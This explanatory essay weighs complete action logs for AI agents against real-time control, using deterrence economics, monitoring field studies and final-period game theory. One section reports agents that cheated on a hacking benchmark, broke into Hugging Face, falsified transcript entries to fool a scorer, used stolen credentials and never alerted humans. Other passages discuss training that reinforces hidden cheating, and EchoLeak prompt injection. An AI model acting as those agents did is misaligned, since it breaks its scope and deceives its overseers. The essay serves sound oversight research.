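# Complete action logs as accountability after the fact, and what they cannot do in place of real-time control

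## What is a complete action log, and how does it differ from real-time control?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, rather than only answering questions. It acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation, often for hours without anyone watching. An action log is a time-ordered record of what the agent received, did and caused. Companies keep these logs, much as airlines fit flight recorders, so that when something goes wrong, people can find out what happened and who should answer for it.

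A log can't stop an action by itself, because by the time a payment appears in the record, the agent has already made it. Real-time control means being able to block or change an action before it takes effect. Accountability after the fact means using records of past actions to investigate, correct and sanction. Anyone who proposes to let agents work freely and log everything is assuming that accountability after the fact can replace much of real-time control.

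### What the log holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that after an agent has caused harm, an investigator would mainly need a record of all its inputs and outputs. The inputs include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and outside information such as web pages and emails. The outputs include the model's answers and its tool calls, which are instructions to other programs ("transfer this sum to that account"). The record also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Each item is recorded with its time and with identifiers for the user, the session and the model version.

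Ezell and colleagues also want logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls, because a fault there can cause an incident even when the model works as intended. For each tool, they want to know how the agent gained access, whose credentials it used, and what state the tool was in before and after. A transcript is the log of one run that includes all of this information.

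Here is a single entry from an invented firm whose agent pays suppliers' invoices.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday 14 September 2026, 10:42:09 |
| Agent | payables-agent, version 3.2, run 8841 |
| Principal | Harlow Joinery; request from M. Okafor, accounts |
| Request | "Pay the approved invoices due this week" |
| Outside information | Invoice 2207, attached to an email that gives a new bank account |
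| Reasoning | "Invoice is on the approved list. Supplier says it has changed banks. Use the new account." |
| Tool call | Transfer £18,400 to account ending 7731, reference 2207 |
| Permission | Grant P-114, approved by M. Okafor at 09:15: up to £20,000, supplier accounts on file only |
| Output | Bank accepts the order, transaction 90355 |

An investigator could learn from this log that the new account came from an email, which is how invoice fraud usually works, and that the permission covered only accounts on file. If the tool call did not include the account number, nobody could tell whether the agent had stayed within that permission. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log shows that a call took place but omits what someone would need to reconstruct it. The paper also proves that if none of the relevant entries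 holds a field that a rule depends on, the log cannot settle whether the agent obeyed that rule, however many other events it contains.

The reasoning line is less trustworthy than the rest of the log because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. It gives an investigator a lead, sometimes a very good one, but the tool call is better evidence of what the agent did.

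A log is complete if it records every relevant event. Completeness differs from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the log. Digital signatures can make later changes detectable, but a signed log may still lack an important payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. Checking the claim "every external action is logged" therefore requires a second record that the agent does not write and that every such action must reach. For payments, the bank statement is enough if someone matches it against the log in both directions. Even then, this check would miss an action that bypassed both records.

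Zhao similarly distinguishes a logged confirmation from a real authorisation. In his example, also invented, an agent emails a document to an outside address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no grant for that email. The agent's log shows a confirmation, but the email broke the firm's policy. By the same reasoning, the payment entry's record of Okafor's approval proves little until someone finds grant P-114 in the system that issued it.

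### Before the act, after it, and in between

Harlow Joinery could have stopped the payment in several ways. Software could refuse any transfer to an account not on file, or hold it until a person approves it. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of flagging transactions above a certain sum for the user to review. Aegis, a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run, can allow a call, block it or pass it to a human reviewer. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

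The perfect score is limited evidence, because the 48 attacks were a curated set and a real attacker would look for one outside it. The delay is more informative. A model takes seconds to produce its next step, so an automatic check adds almost no time by comparison, while human review takes much longer. At the same false-alarm rate, a firm making 10,000 payments a day would have 120 good payments held each day until someone reviewed them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval breed habit and superficial consent. They would reserve human attention for steps that are consequential and hard to reverse.

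Reviewing a log afterwards does not delay the work, and the reviewer may know things that nobody knew at the time. Chan's main argument for logs is that harmful behaviour may be recognisable only long after it occurs, whereas real-time monitoring works best when an overseer can judge a flagged action quickly. For example, an invoice with new bank details may look ordinary when it arrives and suspicious only two weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

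Action logging and real-time control can share software. A program that intercepts every tool call is also well placed to record it in full, but *AgentCap* (2026) cautions that a log entry written as a by-product of blocking can differ from the decision it describes.

Some monitoring falls between approval and later reading, checking the log minutes after a run ends or while it is still going. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI uses a model to review the sessions of internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their completion and send suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole run as it unfolds and can pause the session until the user has looked. OpenAI built it for models that work for days or weeks, because each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something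 nobody would have approved, which a check on single actions misses. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past runs with the new safeguards in place, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the misses to be of low severity. OpenAI was testing its own system, and the replays did not reproduce the original runs exactly.

Such a monitor can stop the agent's next step but not one it has already taken. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, notes that when inspection runs alongside the agent, severe misbehaviour may cascade into an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes. If the payments agent has sent one transfer to a fraudster and is about to send nine more, a monitor with a ten-minute delay may save most of the money. If the fraud needed only one transfer, the same monitor saves nothing unless the bank can still recall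 the payment.

### The moments of an incident

Whether that is possible depends on the order of a few events. The act is the agent's order to transfer the money, on Monday at 10:42. Suppose the bank releases the money at two that afternoon, and the harm begins. On Tuesday at nine the fraudster moves the money abroad, where the bank can no longer recall it. This ends the reversal window, the period after an act in which people can still undo its effects. Discovery comes on a later Monday, 28 September, when the supplier telephones about an unpaid invoice and an accountant finds the entry. Containment comes ninety minutes later, when the firm withdraws the agent's permission to make transfers.

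Detection time is the time from the act to its discovery by someone able to respond, here fourteen days. Response time is the time from that discovery to effective containment, here an hour and a half. An alert that arrives at 10:43 but goes unread does not end the detection time, and neither does a night clerk who sees the problem but has no authority over the agent. An instruction to stop does not end the response time if the agent's credentials still work.

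The order varies. An agent might write faulty code in March that fails in June, and then discovery can come before any harm does. A message to a journalist may have no reversal window at all. In the Harlow case the firm responded fast and it made no difference to the £18,400, because the window had closed thirteen days earlier; it only protected later payments. (Nuclear inspectors have turned this comparison between detection and irreversible harm into a working rule.)

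Nian and colleagues use a related measure, audit detection latency, which is the delay between a violation and the determination that it was one. It is usually longer than detection time, because reaching a verdict takes more work than forming a suspicion strong enough to justify freezing an account. The measure describes how well auditing works, but it isn't part of their test for whether a system is auditable, so Harlow's log could pass with a latency of either fourteen days or fourteen months.

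### What a record can do, and the cost of reading it

A record can deter someone who expects that others will read it and punish the act. Deterrence is the only function of a record that works before anything happens, and it depends on what the actor believes and has to lose. A record can also help people interrupt conduct that is still under way, if someone reads it in time.

A complete action log can support reversal or compensation. The entry for invoice 2207 gives the bank a transaction number for recalling the payment, and the rest of the log shows whether other suppliers "changed banks" that week. Shi and DiFranzo want operators to decide beforehand whether each class of action is reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. They want operators to judge this by consequences, since restoring a file does not retract a release that others have already copied. Compensation can still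 come when it is too late to reverse an action, provided someone is able and obliged to pay.

Finally, people can learn from a record at almost any time after an incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The Harlow payment may have had all three: software that didn't check new bank details, a deceptive email, and a model that treated the email as genuine. Their own example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories left out the prompts and the reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as foreign and complied anyway, and these two faults probably need different repairs.

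Logs provide accountability only if someone reads them, or there is a credible prospect that someone will, and reviewers are scarce. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and each transcript takes up 100 kilobytes. That is one gigabyte a day, so a year of transcripts fits on an ordinary hard disk. But a reviewer who spends five minutes on each transcript would need 833 hours to read one day's output, so the firm would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers to keep up with one agent. This is why OpenAI has a model read the transcripts first. Automated reading leaves fewer transcripts for people to review, but someone still has to decide what to do about the cases it flags, and Chan warns that delay at that stage could cause harm.

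Companies don't keep every transcript, even though storage is cheap. Transcripts hold personal data and trade secrets, and Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy has to limit retention. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no retention at all. A 30-day limit also restricts how long a firm has to discover a problem. If Harlow's supplier had waited five weeks to complain, the firm might have found the transcript deleted.

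### Auditability and accountability

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably, which are auditability, auditing and accountability. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its conduct. Auditing is the act of judging it. Accountability is the goal, and they consider it achievable when an auditor can determine whether the agent complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. The auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is sound. They hold that a gap in any of these makes the verdict unreliable. Their thesis is therefore that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

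Under the thesis, auditability is necessary for accountability but not necessarily sufficient. Shi and DiFranzo think accountability requires much more. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an actor is accountable when it must answer to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and require correction or some other consequence. A log may serve as evidence in that procedure but cannot replace it. On this view, even a flawless audit of the Harlow payment that correctly found fault would not amount to accountability if nobody could make anyone repay the money.

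They worry that good logs will hide the shortfall. As users stop watching each step, they rely on the software around the agent to do the checking. If that software only records, users have to do the checking themselves when it is too late to intervene. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which safeguards a reader could identify. Monitoring or traces were clear in 37, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, a means of recovery in 2, and a way for an affected person to challenge the action in 1.

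These counts are less reliable than they look because one person did most of the coding, nobody checked it independently, and the authors chose the sample for its detail. Researchers writing about tool use have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and 38 of the documents mentioned recovery in some partial form. The counts measure what developers and researchers write about, which may differ from what companies have built.

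The argument does not depend much on the numbers, because a checkpoint that appears after a payment "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo write, however good the record is. Nian and colleagues also assign the prevention of harm to blocking at run time and treat the later checking of policy as a separate job. To divide the work between the two, Shi and DiFranzo propose that the harder an effect is to repair, the more evidence and independent review the action should need before it goes ahead. Harlow's agent could reasonably pay known accounts with only a log, but a first payment to a new account should have waited for a telephone call.

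## When does being recorded deter misconduct?

Letting an agent pay familiar accounts with only a log as a safeguard is safer if the log discourages abuse. Whether it does depends on what people, and perhaps agents, expect a log entry to lead to. In the standard account, which comes from economics, Gary Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere (*Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968).

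### Becker's condition

Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, and p the chance of conviction. With probability p he ends up with Y − f, and otherwise he keeps Y. If U is the value he places on money, the expected utility of the offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For a risk-neutral person, who values every pound gained or lost equally, this reduces to Y − pf. Write g for what the offence brings beyond the best honest alternative, and S for the size of the sanction. The sanction deters him when

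g < p × S.

With an action log, p is the product of four probabilities: that the log captures the act, that someone reviews the entry, that the reviewer recognises the violation, and that someone with authority punishes it. Suppose a firm logs every act, reviewers read 2 per cent of entries and recognise half the violations they read, and the firm punishes every violation they recognise. Then p is 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 per cent, and deterring an offence worth 100 to the offender requires a sanction above 10,000. The table shows the threshold when the firm changes something other than the log.

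| Entries reviewed | Violations recognised | Recognised violations punished | p | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | half | all | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20% | half | all | 10% | 1,000 |
| all | half | all | 50% | 200 |
| all | half | 1 in 50 | 1% | 10,000 |

Better logging would achieve little here. If the firm already logged 90 per cent of actions, logging the rest would raise p only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. p would also be low if the firm read every entry but punished only one in fifty of the violations it recognised.

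This calculation leaves out an advantage of complete logs against repeat offenders. Someone who commits the same offence a hundred times, with a 1 per cent chance of being caught each time, has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If the firm then searches the log and punishes all hundred offences, a sanction of about 160 for each would make the series unprofitable. This requires the firm to have kept the entries that long and the chances of detection to be independent. They aren't independent if reviewers don't know what this kind of violation looks like, because the reviewers will then miss all hundred.

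Becker's formula also bears on whether a firm should spend its effort on catching more offenders or on punishing them harder. For a risk-neutral person only the product matters, so doubling p does the same as doubling S. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a harsher punishment, and someone who likes risk responds more to a likelier one. Judges have long held that certainty deters better than severity, and the studies of seven American felonies that Becker cites mostly agreed. He concludes that offenders, at least over the range of punishments in use, tend to like risk. (Another possibility, outside his model, is that people give little thought to a punishment they don't expect to receive.)

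A harsher punishment, S, can make up for a low p only up to a point. If offenders are risk-neutral, the best policy in Becker's model is to cut p almost to zero and raise S to match, which saves the cost of catching people. A firm could likewise read almost none of its logs and threaten ruinous penalties. But people can't pay more than they have, and Becker notes that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is harsh, in which case raising S lowers p.

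Deterrence also depends on how likely the offender thinks detection is. A 2 per cent review rate does little to deter someone who knows that reviewers read only Monday's entries and so acts on Tuesday.

### Teachers, nurses and police officers

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes how Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, tested a small and nearly certain sanction for teacher absence. The charity runs village schools with one teacher each, and before the experiment its teachers were absent 44 per cent of the time. It gave teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as attended if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and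 50 rupees, a little over a dollar, for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month and a reminder that repeated absence could cost them their jobs.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teacher absence averaged 21 per cent in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests. The probability of punishment, Becker's p, was close to 1 because staff counted the photographs and based pay on the count, so 50 rupees was enough to change many teachers' behaviour. The comparison teachers faced the much larger threat of dismissal, but Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study.

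The camera may have had some effect apart from the money. To separate the two, Duflo and her colleagues relied on a difference in timing: the camera ran every day, but the bonus began only after ten days of attendance in a month. A teacher who had attended few days by late in the month gained nothing by coming in, but when the new month began, each day again counted towards the bonus. The researchers used changes in attendance as these incentives shifted to estimate how teachers responded to pay. When they set the bonus to zero in their model, it closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, so the bonus could account for the difference without any separate effect from the camera. The model also predicted attendance well under a later pay scheme. This is good evidence but not a direct test, since no group of teachers had cameras without the bonus.

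The same charity, Seva Mandir, then tried something similar with government nurses. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the nurse at each of 33 randomly chosen single-nurse health centres had to stamp a register three times every Monday. The machine that stamped the date and time was password-protected and locked in place. A nurse absent on more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if this happened in a second month she would be suspended. Seva Mandir kept the record, but the government's health officials decided which absences to excuse and made the deductions.

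| Nurse present on Mondays | Monitored centres | Comparison centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The first comparison figure is uncertain because checks at the comparison centres began only in September. The decline in the monitored centres is clearer, with nurses present on only about a quarter of Mondays by July 2007.

As attendance fell, the official data showed more "exempt days" and more days on which the nurse reported a broken machine, but no rise in recorded absences. Some machines looked as though someone had thrown them at a wall. Only a nurse's supervisors could grant exemptions, and they would not share their lists with the researchers. The researchers did establish that official meetings had not become more frequent. The exemptions that increased were for field work such as surveys, where nobody could check whether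 the nurse had gone. Officials deducted pay early in the scheme, but few nurses lost pay in the later months.

Banerjee and colleagues think the officials could not openly refuse a scheme ordered by the district head, and that nurses were pressing them to end it. Excusing absences nominally satisfied both the district head and the nurses. The records still showed who had stamped, but they no longer had consequences. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. That seems too strong as a general rule, because some nurses really were at vaccination sessions and a scheme without exemptions would have punished them. The officials could have kept their discretion if someone outside the health service had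 been able to check a sample of the exemptions.

The nurses also knew that Monday was the monitored day. In October, about 60 per cent were present on Mondays and fewer than 30 per cent on other days. But over the whole first period, attendance in the monitored centres was about 28 percentage points higher than in the comparison centres on Mondays and 23 points higher on other days. The nurses were therefore not making up for Mondays by staying away more during the rest of the week.

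Officials may also decline to enforce a rule because they find it unreasonable. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), an International Growth Centre presentation on monitoring doctors' attendance, reports that monitoring happened only with outside help and that nobody enforced the contracts. The rules required doctors to be present seven days a week and to remain in remote postings, and attendance in the most rural places was 15 per cent. Monitoring raised doctors' attendance only where the local council had been inactive. The presenters suspected that active councils already secured as much attendance as they wanted. If a company's policy for its agents forbids much of what its staff need done, the company can likewise expect staff to grant exemptions.

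Police cameras are a harder case, because the recording worked but behaviour did not noticeably change. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. Those officers uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 in the comparison group. Cameras led to an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, which is compatible with anything from about 100 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57, with a standard error of 41. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

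Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for finding no effect. Officers without cameras might also have behaved better, since about a third of calls brought both groups together, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have had whatever effect a camera can have, but the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer people are filming. Officers reported their own use of force, so the data would not have shown a fall in unreported force, though the researchers thought a large fall implausible.

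The trial varied who wore a camera, but not how often supervisors watched the footage or what happened to officers whose footage looked bad. At over 11 minutes a video, the camera group would have produced about 145,000 hours of footage a year, and an officer could reasonably guess that most of it would go unwatched. The result therefore fits Becker's condition with a low p, but doesn't establish it. It also fits the simpler idea that officers don't calculate much in the seconds before using force. In trials elsewhere, force rose at some sites and fell at others, so the Washington result doesn't prove that cameras never matter. It does weaken the assumption that recording people is enough to make them behave better.

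### What counts as a sanction for an AI agent

Withholding 50 rupees could influence a Seva Mandir teacher because she wanted the money. It's less obvious what an AI agent stands to lose. The penalties usually suggested are retraining the model, withdrawing it from use, and making the company behind it pay.

Retraining can work without deterring anything, because it changes the model directly. Becker's inequality still applies, even if the model neither fears nor foresees the penalty, because reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns more reward more common. Suppose cheating on a task earns 100 points more than honest work, and reviewers catch it 1 per cent of the time. If the penalty is below 10,000 points, cheating earns more on average and training will tend to strengthen it. If hiding the cheat makes the penalty less likely, training can strengthen the hiding too. A developer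 who wants to train on what the logs reveal therefore has to catch a good share of the violations first.

The threat of retraining, unlike retraining itself, could affect an agent's behavior only if the agent gave some weight to how the model will behave in future. Withdrawing the model protects users from more harm of the same kind, but the run that caused the harm may have ended weeks before anyone read its transcript. Neither threat would deter an agent that gives no weight to anything after its current task.

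A company does have assets and usually a future, so Becker's condition fits it much better. If Harlow Joinery, the invented firm whose agent paid a fraudster £18,400, has to bear the loss, it has a reason to read more of the log or to check new bank details before paying. Liability affects the agent only through such decisions. It can also backfire, because a company that pays only for violations its own logs prove can save money by keeping fewer logs or not looking at them. Counting a missing record against the company restores the incentive to keep good records.

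Logs may deter the people around an agent more reliably than the agent itself. If a Harlow employee added a false invoice to the approved list, the permission system would record their name and the time, and they could lose their job. The outsider who emailed the false bank details left only an email address, and the firm has no leverage over him.

### Agents that expected a reader

An incident in July 2026 showed how some AI agents behaved when they expected a person, or at least a program, to read their transcripts. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood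 Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task requires the agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions warned that any other method would count as a failure. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the specified way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found one another on an unauthorised message board.

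Within hours the agents knew how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. So the agents acted as if the scorer was likely to catch them this way, when the true chance was zero.

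This belief changed the agents' behaviour. One agent told its successor that the group had a way to produce the flag but could not use that method, because the scorer would look at how they got it. But agents rarely responded by giving up on cheating. The agent that coordinated much of the work set out to make flags look properly earned and to remove signs that agents had seen them beforehand. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. As far as the investigators could find, these entries were all small tests.

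Becker's condition compares offending with not offending, but an agent that expects its log to be read may also offend and hide the offence. Suppose hiding costs c and lowers the chance of punishment from p to q. Deterrence then requires the gain to be smaller than both p × S and c + q × S. In the earlier example, the offence was worth 100 and the sanction was 10,000. If reviewers now read everything and p is 50 per cent, offending openly has an expected cost of 5,000. But if hiding costs 40 and cuts the chance of punishment to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost falls to 50, which is less than the gain. More review or a larger sanction makes hiding more worthwhile, unless the firm also makes hiding harder.

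The July agents seem to have weighed risks in roughly this way at times. Near the end of its run, one agent considered an additional way of interfering with the scoring. In its written reasoning, it put the risk of spoiling its own result at over 10 per cent, and later at perhaps over 20 per cent. It judged that the method would help only if its existing cheat failed, which it thought less than 5 per cent likely, so it dropped the idea. The prospect of losing its score influenced how this agent cheated but did not stop it from cheating.

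Other agents had seen a flag improperly and expected to be disqualified whatever they did next. Their peers used this to talk them into experiments that could wreck their runs. A punishment can't deter a further offence if the offender already expects to receive it in full. An actor with no future to lose presents a more general form of this problem. Reducing the penalty for agents that stop and report what they have done might help by leaving them a reason to stop.

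The agents' own misgivings restrained them little more than the expectation of a scorer did. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Yet of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined it. One refused altogether because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but went on using stolen credentials. A proposal to email a dataset's owner was dropped when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

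Most of the concealment was aimed at automated checks, and reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. The agents also did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. One agent wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. The unaltered reasoning helped the investigators, who could read the agents' plans in the agents' own words. Telling agents that reviewers read their reasoning might deter some misconduct, but it might also teach them to write less candidly, which would deprive later investigators of some of their best evidence.

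These proportions may not generalise. The dataset covers only agents that had found the message board, many of them with impossible tasks, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Every agent had access to the same paper about the scorer, so there is no comparison group that expected its log to go unread. The investigators also relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and these made mistakes. To measure deterrence, an experimenter would have to give identical agents the same tasks but tell them different things about who reads the log and what happens next, much as the Washington trial gave cameras to only some officers.

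A teacher who disliked losing 50 rupees could earn it back by going to school, but an agent with an impossible task got no credit for being honest, so its gain from cheating, g, was the whole value of a pass. Becker's model predicts that people offend less when honest work pays better. This suggests that developers could have the scorer in a test like ExploitGym give credit to an agent that shows its task is impossible and says so. That would lower g, and even a modest chance of being caught might then be enough to deter cheating.

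## Why do records fail to deter a decisive last act?

Credit for honest work, pay and the fear of dismissal influence actors only while they still have something to gain or lose. Near the end of a job, contract or term of office, sanctions may no longer be able to affect a wrongdoer, so even a complete record of the act gives no reason to hold back. Economists call this the final-period problem.

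### Reasoning back from the end

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) gives the best-known illustration. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. The obvious strategy is to fight the first few entrants so that the rest stay away.

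The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why this threat fails in theory. In the 20th town there is no later competitor to frighten, so the chain shares the market for a payoff of 2 rather than fight a price war for 0. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would not change what happens in the 20th, and the chain shares the 19th market too. The same argument applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, solves a game from its last move, and here it predicts 20 entries and no price wars. The competitors know exactly how the chain has treated everyone before them, but that record doesn't help them predict what it will do next.

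Selten did not think real managers would behave like this. In the working-paper version, Selten (1974) wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour, and thought that explaining the behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality.

Backward induction also undoes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Suppose that in each round two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the last round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

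Cooperation can survive if there is no fixed last round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, which is lower if the player is impatient or the game may stop. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

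δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so deterring it requires each round to count for at least half as much as the one before (δ ≥ 1/2). In a known last round δ is zero, and the condition fails whenever the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R).

An employee's position is similar. Suppose he would gain 100 by cheating, the firm has a 0.2 chance of catching him, and keeping the job is worth 1,000 more to him than leaving it. His expected loss from being caught is 200, so he stays honest. In his last period the job has no future value, so he has nothing to lose and takes the 100. He would do so even if the firm logged everything, read all of it and was certain to catch him. In practice, a job's future value falls gradually. Deterrence fails in this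 example once that value is below 500, so if the 1,000 represents four more years at 250 a year, the firm has reason to worry from about two years before he leaves.

Unlike in Selten's game, the temptation does not spread back to the employee's first day, because dismissing a cheat costs the firm little and he can expect to be dismissed for cheating in any year, whereas each price war costs the chain money. If a company relied on one AI system for most of its work, withdrawing it might be as expensive as a price war, and the threat of withdrawal would then be weak long before any final period.

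### Mayors, governors and laboratory players

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses government audits of Brazilian municipalities to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with those who could not. The mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. Both groups faced the same system of audits, so record-keeping probably does not explain the difference. Experience is harder to rule out, because a mayor in his last permitted term has had longer to learn how to misappropriate resources.

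Mayors in their last term could still go to prison. Ferraz and Finan reported in a 2009 working paper that the gap in corruption between these mayors and those who could run again was wider where judicial punishment was less likely, which makes sense if courts can supply some of the deterrence that elections no longer do. The gap was also wider where people had less access to information, which is more surprising because voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor. Perhaps publicity also restrains mayors who are leaving, for example by making prosecution more likely.

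The evidence on American governors is weaker. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a term limit ruled out re-election, but only under Democrats. They also found that the resulting fiscal cycle lowered state income when the limit applied. But raising taxes isn't misconduct, and a governor who no longer needs votes may be doing what he thinks is right. The difference in taxes and spending also faded in later decades.

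A simple comparison of last-term with first-term governors can hide a real loss of accountability behind a gain in competence. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separates the two effects. To isolate accountability, it compares governors who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. To isolate competence, it compares governors in different terms who had the same prospects of re-election, since those in later terms have more experience and have already survived an election. The two effects were of similar size.

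Experimenters can fix the last round of a game and tell the players when it is. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments of this kind with a new one. The payoffs and the number of rounds significantly affected how much people cooperated at first, although backward induction predicts defection from the start regardless of either. As people played more games, they tended to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and that round came earlier with experience. They seem to learn the last steps of the backward-induction argument by practice rather than work out the whole argument in advance. An AI model that goes through thousands of training runs with a visible end could have more such practice than any of these players.

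### When the act removes the punishment

The firm knows when the employee will leave, so it can take back his keys the week before. But some acts put the actor beyond punishment, and the actor chooses when to commit them. A general who overthrows a government, for example, takes over the courts that would have tried him. Everyone knows who led the coup without a log, but the sanction S in Becker's condition is then zero, so p × S is zero even if p is 1.

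A less extreme version arises when the harm is more than the wrongdoer could pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and also spend too little on running it safely.

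Suppose a precaution costs 2,700 and cuts the chance of an accident that would do 100,000 of harm from 10 to 2 per cent. It prevents 8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident he causes. Someone with only 30,000 in assets cannot pay more than that, so the precaution saves him 8 per cent of 30,000, or 2,400, and he skips it. Under a negligence rule, he owes nothing if he took proper care, so the precaution saves him 10 per cent of 30,000, or 3,000, and he takes it. Shavell proves that, in general, a negligence rule can lead people to take proper care even when they have too few assets for strict liability to do so. If their assets are low enough, neither rule works.

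The injurer has little reason to buy full insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that it would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer with too few assets buys no insurance. If insurance is compulsory, injurers take the right amount of care when insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't observe them, a fully insured injurer takes no care. Action logs could therefore serve a purpose other than punishment, because an insurer with access to them could check whether an AI company reviews its agents' work and charge it less if it does.

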